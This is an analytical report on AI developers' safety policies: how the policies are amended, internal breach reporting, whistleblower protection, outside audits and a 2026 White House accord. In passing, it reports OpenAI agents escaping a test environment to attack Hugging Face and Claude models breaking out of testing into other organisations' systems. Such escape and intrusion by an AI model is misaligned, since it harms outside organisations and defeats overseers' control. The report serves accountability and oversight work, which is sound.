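A short amendment can matter as much as a rewrite. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote that set out which thieves its level 3 security standard had to stop, days before it first applied the standard. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and any employee who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request that access.

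Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that large numbers of would-be weapon makers were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who stole and published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy. Karnofsky later wrote that some staff had thought the standard required protection against colleagues with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its limits on how fast data could leave its network.

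OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 was easier to see, because OpenAI announced it and explained where it would now handle the subject. A "high" score for persuasion used to block a release, but now no persuasion score can trigger the framework's launch restrictions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later, which suggests that the case for dropping persuasion was at least open to dispute.

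Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times, and some of the changes strengthened outside checks. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requires its approval of the reviewers. Previously Anthropic only had to consult the Trust. The Trust can't insist that the results be public, because Anthropic allows for a "public or private" review.

Version 3.3, from May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. The original covered models that significantly helped teams backed by experts, while the new one covers models that can substitute for world-leading specialists. The new threshold looks harder to meet, although Anthropic described it as a better match for the threat.

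In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read them, and Anthropic relied on those readers to object if the public version hid too much. Now Anthropic must give the full report to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change weakens an internal check, but access is still wider than under version 2.2, which gave most staff only summaries. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version.

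### Telling learning from retreat

A company may see a revision to its policy as the result of learning, while its critics see a retreat. Three questions help to show which it is. They are whether the company made the change before or after the old rule would have applied, whether it named the protection it was removing, and whether anyone outside management had to agree.

| Change | Timing | What the company disclosed | Agreement outside management |
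|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes persuasion, April 2025 | Before OpenAI had announced a "high" score for persuasion | The change and where the subject went | None required in advance |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Days before the standard first applied | The exclusion, with reasons and a redline | Board approval, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | About nine months before it said it had met the research threshold | The move to industry recommendations, but not every lost duty | Board approval, after consulting the Trust |
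| Anthropic limits unredacted reports, July 2026 | The month before its next Risk Report | The limit, with reasons and a redline | Board approval, after consulting the Trust |

The timing of a policy change matters because a company with a finished model already knows how the old rule would constrain it. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and the next version of the policy extended the limit to six months. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. That may be right, but the explanation would have been more persuasive if the company had given it before missing the deadline.

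Version 3.0 is harder to judge. Anthropic changed the rule before it applied, and Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. But Anthropic's leaders could already see the old thresholds approaching. In November, Anthropic declared that a research threshold had been met. The nearest equivalent in version 2.2 called for security against state-level thieves. The old rule would not necessarily have stopped work that month, because the two definitions differ and the November finding rested on future models.

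A company could address these questions in its amendment clause by letting stricter rules take effect at once, but requiring 30 days' public notice and the consent of a body outside management before it weakens or removes a duty. The notice would list every duty affected, and the old rule would continue to apply to any model already in testing. The outside body would also decide whether a change counted as a weakening, since a company can describe almost any change as a clarification. Because a bad rule would stay in force for at least another month, the body would need the power to shorten the notice period when keeping the old rule would be dangerous.

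## Finding breaches from inside the company

A developer can stop following its policy without amending it. Staff can miss a deadline, skip a test or leave a filter switched off without anyone deciding to violate the policy, and outsiders will seldom see it. Whether the breach is discovered then depends on the company's own records and on employees willing to report it.

### From a missed duty to the board

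Staff need a list of the steps that were due to spot one that was missed. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The table shows how such a list might begin for version 3.4. The duties and deadlines are Anthropic's, but the records in the last column are suggestions.

| Duty | When it falls due | Record that would show compliance |
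|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old | The publication date and the coverage date |
| Publish an analysis of a model used only inside the company, if it may pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed | Within 30 days of determining this | The dated determination and the published analysis |
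| Send the Risk Report to outside reviewers, when the policy calls for a review | Within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust | The dates of both deliveries |
| Keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or report noteworthy changes | Continuously, with changes generally going into the next report | A dated log of changes to each safeguard |
| Update the board on reports of noncompliance | Every quarter | Board minutes |

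An outsider can check the first row from public documents, but checking the others requires access to the company's files. The 30-day deadline in the second row starts only when Anthropic makes its determination, so a company could easily avoid the deadline by putting off the determination. The list should therefore also record when someone first raised the question.

Suppose a company with this rule makes its determination on 1 March and has published nothing by 31 March. On 1 April an employee who didn't help write the analysis compares the list with the company's website, sees that the analysis is missing and reports it to someone who wasn't responsible for the deadline. An investigator then finds out why. If an author was simply late, publishing the analysis may be enough. If nobody knew about the duty, the company also has to look for other models it missed. The board should hear what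 went wrong and whether the correction worked.

This process can fail before anyone makes a report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment. A better reporting channel might have helped if staff saw the signs and managers ignored them, but if nobody saw them, only better monitoring would have helped.

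### Anthropic's noncompliance procedure

Anthropic has a dedicated procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own name. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

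Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct confirmed breaches in proportion to their seriousness, and document the reports and findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, which is useful because a long run of rejected reports may point to a problem with whoever is rejecting them. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

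Anthropic first published its detailed rules for this procedure in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who report wrongdoing, described them in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff made anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool, and research partners and evaluation organisations could apparently use it too. Complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president. In February 2026 the company added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Many employees will be unsure, and will find it easier to ask a question than to accuse a colleague.

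The weak point is still the officer, who interprets the policy and approves decisions under it. An employee who reports that the company released a model in breach of the policy may be challenging a decision the officer approved. Anthropic doesn't state in the policy whether such a report "concerns the conduct" of the officer, or who would decide that. The board member who receives the report could also be an executive, since the clause doesn't require an independent director.

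Optional public notice is reasonable while a security flaw remains open, but it also lets the company keep quiet about a breach that is merely embarrassing. Some breaches would appear in the next Risk Report because the company must report noteworthy departures from earlier safeguards. For the rest, the policy could require public notice within 90 days and let the company withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

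### What other developers publish

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers many kinds of wrongdoing, from fraud to harassment, and lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as one example of a safety concern.

| Question | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | Yes, through an Integrity Line |
| Who handles a report about a breach of the safety policy? | The officer or another executive, as the reporter chooses | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
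| Does the company investigate? | Yes | Formally only if it treats the report as misconduct |
| How soon does the reporter hear back? | No deadline in the main policy | For misconduct, a target of two business days for a receipt and an update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances |
| When does the board hear? | Every quarter, and promptly if a confirmed breach is a material safety risk | If staff decide to escalate the report |

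OpenAI investigates intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. For other safety concerns, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Suppose a team releases a model without a required test. Investigators should gather documents and interview those involved if the team skipped the test on purpose, but Compliance may only review how the decision was made if the team forgot. Someone has to look into the case before anyone can tell whether the team meant to skip the test.

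OpenAI justifies the softer process by saying that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that judging a concern often takes a lot of context. That is a sensible reason to discuss whether a filter is good enough, but a weaker one when nobody carried out a step the framework required. Someone drafting a policy could therefore send every report of a missed step to an investigator and leave disagreements to discussion.

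AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind from a frontier developer. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. The policy still described no way to appeal and did not make clear how independent Compliance was from executives. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by then.

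AI developers may have internal rules on whistleblowing. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored eight companies on whether they explicitly protected people who reported breaches of safety frameworks and similar commitments. Three scored 10 and five scored 0. One of the three scored 0 on a related item covering reports that a company had deceived outside evaluators or suppressed test results. Staff who discover that kind of breach need protection more than most, because someone is already trying to hide it.

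### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies drew on interviews with current and former insiders. *Call on AI Companies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder.

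Interviews like these show that the problem exists but not how common it is. AIWI has also worked with Coventry University to set up an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier developers, and says it will publish a report. The report won't compare or rank the companies, so it won't show whether OpenAI's staff trust their published policy more than Meta's staff trust an unpublished one. A company could ask its employees each year whether they know where to report a breach and whether they would do it, and give the board the answers.

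People have some reason to distrust internal reporting. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which runs a large whistleblower programme, showing that in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, the person had reported internally first. That is partly because most people start internally anyway, including 75% of those behind successful SEC cases in 2021. If both percentages described the same population, retaliation would be about six times as likely for people who reported internally first (95/75 divided by 5/25). They describe different groups, so the real ratio could be well above or below six.

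Internal reports don't always resolve the problem. AIWI looked at six cases with publicly identified whistleblowers. All six people tried internal channels before going outside, and each case led to some change at the company. The sample leaves out anyone whose employer fixed the problem quietly or who gave up.

### Internal audit

A hotline is useful only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided to report it. Internal auditors, the third of the three lines of defence, look for problems without waiting for a complaint. They are company employees, but they don't run the work they check. Schuett, who applied the three-lines model to AI companies, has also argued that frontier developers need such auditors, and suggested that the auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

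An auditor might pick ten model releases and ask for the same records for each: the test results, the pass mark, the date someone set it and the signature of the person who accepted the remaining risk. If the team set three of the pass marks after seeing the results, the auditor has found a breach that no employee may have thought worth reporting. The auditor should work from the original logs rather than the team's summary.

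If the auditors reported to the head of research, that person could soften a finding about their own release, narrow the next audit or cut the auditors' budget. Reporting to the chief executive doesn't solve this, because the chief executive usually approves releases. The board, normally through its audit committee, should therefore appoint and dismiss the head of audit, set the audit budget and receive the findings unedited. Managers can still correct factual errors, as long as the board sees both versions.

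Anthropic promises to review its implementation of the policy regularly, but the policy doesn't specify who receives the results or whether the officer may carry out the review. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations of misconduct. That informs directors about complaints but doesn't give them anyone to look for unreported breaches.

Internal auditors, like others who check a company's work, find it hard to be both independent and expert, and their audits help only if directors are willing to act on bad news.

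### Protection from retaliation

Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. This became public in May 2024. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the practice.

Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers someone an agreement with such a clause, that person may reveal that the clause exists. This matters because OpenAI's agreements drew little attention until 2024.

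A company can also pressure current staff without any special agreement. Most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them at any time without cause, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that they could lose lucrative future payouts. OpenAI's policy bans retaliation, but AIWI warns that such promises generally create no enforceable rights unless the company makes them explicitly binding.

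California's Senate Bill 53 gives some employees firmer protection. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract or policy to prevent them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

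Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in them. In January, AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not commit to monthly updates, quarterly reports or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, though the company might provide them in practice.

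The protections have several gaps:

- They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who stumbles on a breach would mainly have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law. OpenAI does open its anonymous channel to all staff.
- The listed recipients don't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR.
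- The law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Breaking a promise that appears only in a separate voluntary policy may not count as a violation.

The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, protects people from retaliation if they report securities violations to the SEC, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it doesn't protect those who report only inside the company. A national bill to protect AI whistleblowers had not passed when AIWI wrote in January. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets.

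### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said it had investigated and found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not give the specific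 reasons publicly or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. Each also gave an individual account:

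- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had tried to follow the policies as they then stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said he had consulted his managers, coordinated with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
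- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company may have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and people who have lost their jobs have an interest in defending their conduct. The accounts of Korbak's case may also conflict less than they seem to, since he could have acted in good faith and still crossed a line that OpenAI considered clear. The letter describes internal policies for the investigation as "being developed in real time".

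OpenAI's public policy doesn't specify what staff may tell an outside evaluator that the company has invited in, as it had invited METR, a private organisation. The policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct and protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other government bodies. OpenAI may have more detailed rules that it hasn't published. Anthropic's policy sets out what outside reviewers of a Risk Report receive, but not what staff may say when they answer the reviewers' follow-up questions.

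Under vague rules like these, a cautious employee may withhold something an evaluator needs, a helpful one may disclose a trade secret, and managers can decide later which of them broke the rules. The researchers said their dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Wang's case concerns access to email rather than outside contacts, and IT records should show whether she asked the company to remove her access.

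Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that the dismissals show that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and it relied on employees like Korbak to explain what it found.

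A developer could agree a short written rule before an evaluator arrives. The rule would name the employees who may speak to the evaluator, list the material they can share freely, and name someone who must answer their questions about anything else within a day. The company would keep a record of each answer so that people could check later what had been allowed. It could also require an independent director to review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has reported a safety concern or works with an outside evaluator. If managers feared a leak during the review, they could suspend the person's access to sensitive systems while still paying them in full.

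## Auditing by outsiders

An outside evaluator who is free to talk to staff still needs a defined task. The company might want them to check whether it followed the steps in its policy, whether its risk assessment is sound, or whether its safeguards are good enough. People call all of these audits, but they need different evidence, and a company can pass one and fail the others.

### What an auditor can check

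| Question | Evidence the auditor needs | Access the auditor needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow the steps? | Dated test records, minutes and signed approvals | Internal documents and some interviews | Whether the steps reduce the risk |
| Is the risk assessment sound? | The full assessment, the raw test results and any evidence left out | The staff who ran the tests, and ideally the model, to repeat or add tests | Whether the safeguards work as described |
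| Are the safeguards good enough? | Results of the auditor's own attacks on the filters and security, with monitoring logs | The live systems, and a version of the model without its filters | Whether they will still work against new attacks or a stronger model |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a compliance review as a check on whether a company has followed the steps in its policy. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the policy, and the way the company carries it out, can control the risk.

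Suppose a company promises to test its biology filter before each release against a pass mark set in advance. It sets the mark at 85%, the filter stops 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the right executive signs the approval before launch. A compliance reviewer should pass the company, even though 100 dangerous requests got through. The records don't show whether 85% was a sensible mark or whether the testers were as skilled as a real attacker, so someone reviewing the risk assessment would ask about both. A tester trying to break the safeguards might find a single jailbreak that works every time.

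Failing a compliance review doesn't show that a company is dangerous either. Anthropic broke its own rule in 2024 by finishing a round of tests three days late, but the delay probably made little difference to the risk.

Compliance reviews are still useful because they deal mostly in facts that a company can hardly dispute, such as a missing signature. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Rivals could also use the results. OpenAI, for example, may relax a safeguard if it can confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, and a published review would be better evidence of that than a rumour.

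Vague wording is the main obstacle to outside audits. Anthropic promises to send its Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, which a reviewer can check by comparing two dates. But it also says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards don't significantly increase risk, and two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether it had. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the policy into a list of controls before the review starts and checking each one. A reviewer who can't decide whether the company has kept a promise can say so, which at least shows the company which sentence to rewrite.

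### Who does the review and what they see

No type of firm is an obvious choice of auditor. Homewood and colleagues rated six types on their expertise, reputation and ability to handle secrets. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rated high for experience of compliance reviews but low for knowledge of AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research rated high for knowledge of AI but low for experience of compliance reviews. Firms that audit everyday uses of AI rated medium on both but low on protecting sensitive information. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and one of the researchers works at METR, but the difference between the accountants and the evaluators is plausible. The obvious remedy is to hire one of each, though this would complicate the contracts and leave some doubt about who answers for a mistake.

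Homewood and colleagues combine their answers to the main design questions into three packages.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What the reviewer sees | Public documents, organisation charts and the like | Those, internal reports and staff interviews | Those, day-to-day operations and technical systems |
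| Yardstick | The policy as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

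Under the minimalist package, a company could announce a review by a world-famous firm that had read little more than the company's published policy and an organisation chart. The company would not have to disclose the result or act on it. This may be a sensible way to try out the process, but outsiders should give such a review almost no weight. Anyone reading about an audit should check what the auditor had access to before considering the auditor's reputation.

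Companies have good reasons to limit reviewers' access. Reviewers may learn how a developer protects its model weights, and one study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Other industries manage this risk by keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, logging every file a reviewer opens and giving each reviewer only part of the material. These measures slow the work, but they are better than withholding the evidence.

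Staff may also hold back because they fear retaliation or worry that a confidentiality agreement covers what the reviewer is asking about. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and a reviewer who interviewed those colleagues would have to allow for that. The company has a legal worry too, because a review showing that it knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence. Law firms appeal to companies with this worry because they can often keep their findings confidential under attorney-client privilege, but that confidentiality makes their reviews less useful to the public.

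### Who pays, and what happened at Enron

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. Homewood and colleagues point out that small auditing firms feel this pressure most, since one large client can supply much of their income. They add that companies usually want an auditor with a good reputation, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs.

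Enron's collapse shows the limits of relying on an auditor's reputation to keep its audits honest. The American energy company went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, together roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The firm could easily have afforded to lose Enron's business, but that business mattered far more to the partners and the Houston office that handled it.

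The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner to hand over the account after five years. A public board inspects the audit firms, and a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, although the audited company still pays.

Anthropic has adopted some similar protections for the reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, which is a stronger check than letting managers pick. But Anthropic's example of a reviewer to avoid is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely"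 on Anthropic and similar companies. The revenue part of that description would not have ruled out Andersen as Enron's auditor, because Andersen earned 99.4% of its income from other clients.

AI auditors will find it harder to be independent than accountants do, because they have so few possible clients. A specialist firm that earned equal fees from six frontier developers would lose a sixth of its income if one of them left, nearly thirty times the share of Andersen's income that came from Enron. Working without a fee doesn't fully solve this, since a reviewer who offends the company may not be invited back.

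*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

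Some evidence suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other auditors repeat a sample of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much the central fund achieved on its own. A measurement of smoke is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its developers.

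Even an independent auditor needs a standard to audit against. Accountants compare a company's books with accounting rules that the company didn't write. Auditors of AI developers often have only the developer's own policy, and a developer with an undemanding policy can easily comply.

### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much its conclusions depend on trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

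In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor examines a particular system over a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require progressively less trust in the company. At AAL-4, checking is continuous and the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when the paper came out in January.

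At AAL-2 the audit widens to the whole company, which matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger. An auditor at this level would also look at information security, models in use inside the company and how its leaders make safety decisions.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings warrant. An AAL-2 audit could find, very reliably, that a company's safeguards are poor. A company that advertises its level without the findings therefore tells customers little about whether its models are safe.

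Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and its filters, and would lapse when any of those conditions changed. Auditors would return after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the parts that change every day. This would cost more than yearly visits, but those are too infrequent for companies that release several models a year.

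The paper has 48 authors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models and would probably gain from a larger market for this work. Not every author endorses every claim.

### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. External reviewers of a Risk Report judge the company's reasoning and its estimate of the risk. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether the company kept its main procedural promises. Anthropic states that this second review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

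The table follows one Risk Report through the process, using invented dates and assuming that Anthropic takes nearly as long as the rules allow.

| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Coverage date: the report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of this day | No more than 30 days before publication |
| 24 March | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | They also decide on any resulting plans |
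| 25 March | The board and the Trust receive it | "Promptly" after approval |
| 31 March | Anthropic publishes a redacted version | Three to six months after the previous report |
| 1 April | External reviewers receive the private version | Within a week of the board and the Trust |
| 1 May | Reviewers publish their comments | Anthropic asks for them within 30 days of receipt |
| 30 June to 30 September | Anthropic publishes the next report | Three to six months after the last one |
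| Once, at no fixed date | A third party reviews procedural compliance | "Approximately" every year |

The reviewers' comments arrive 61 days after the coverage date and more than a month after the chief executive and the officer made their decision, so they can influence only later decisions. Anthropic has said that it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this. Under the current rules, even a review finished by then would come after the executives' approval, so reviewers could affect the decision only if they were given the draft.

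If Anthropic waited until 30 September to publish its next Risk Report, the latest full public account would be seven months old by then. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and also for some riskier internal models. But the duty to commission external reviews applies only to Risk Reports.

Reviewers see much more of the report than the public does. Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety. In the reviewers' version, it may redact only material that it is legally forbidden to share or must withhold to keep its legal rights, and it says that sensitivity alone is not a good enough reason. It can divide the report among several reviewers as long as at least one sees each section. Dividing it this way protects secrets, but it could leave nobody outside the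 company able to judge the argument as a whole.

Reviewers also comment on whether the stated reasons for redactions are convincing and whether any redacted text is material to their disagreements with Anthropic. They can't reveal what that text says, so readers may learn that it matters without learning why. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

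Under the policy, reviewers mainly receive a document. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" on their follow-up questions, but it doesn't promise them access to its models, filters or logs. Reviewers can therefore find a gap in the argument that a filter works without necessarily being able to test the filter. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the review seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because it covers the whole company, as at AAL-2, but still relies largely on the company's own account, as at AAL-1.

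The rules for the yearly procedural review are much less detailed. Anthropic doesn't state in the policy who chooses the reviewer, whether the rules on conflicts of interest apply, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. It could fix this by adding a sentence that extends its existing rules for Risk Reports to this review.

#### When external review is obligatory

Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review of any Risk Report.

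The redaction half of this test is well designed. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so managers can't avoid a review by disagreeing. Anthropic can avoid a review by redacting less, which would be a good outcome. The other half depends on a conclusion about Anthropic's models that only Anthropic can reach.

The duty to get an external review depends on a particular model having crossed the research threshold. In November, Anthropic found that the company had met that threshold but Claude Mythos 5.2 had not, so it is unclear whether the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, will need a review. The simplest solution would be for Anthropic to commission one anyway, or for the Trust to request it.

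### What METR's reviews have found

This year METR found the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report inadequate, but in November it agreed with the August report's conclusion that the risk was low. Since it reached both verdicts, METR is probably not just trying to please Anthropic. Its reviews are the best evidence so far that outside experts can examine a developer's confidential reasoning and still criticise it in public. But they all concern the soundness of a risk assessment, so they don't establish whether Anthropic followed its procedures or whether its filters would stop a determined attacker.

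They also show how quickly a review goes out of date. METR's November review covered the models in use on 15 July and appeared 16 weeks later. Four days after that, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2. METR's conclusion about the July models may still be right, but customers could learn little from it about Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to act on a critical review, or even to reply. There is a case for leaving the decision with Anthropic, because if METR, the reviewer, could overrule the company, it would in effect be running part of Anthropic without being accountable for the results. A smaller step would be to require Anthropic to publish a written reply within 30 days, saying which criticisms it accepts and what it will change.

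### The White House accord

Until recently, each company decided for itself whether to have an outside auditor. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have one when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which both have frontier safety policies, did not sign it.

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

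- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

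This is close to the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outside auditor added. The passage about models breaking into systems came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding". The government had announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between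 developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met with the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| By the end of | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Create a safety team of its own staff to keep watch on its models |
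| December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
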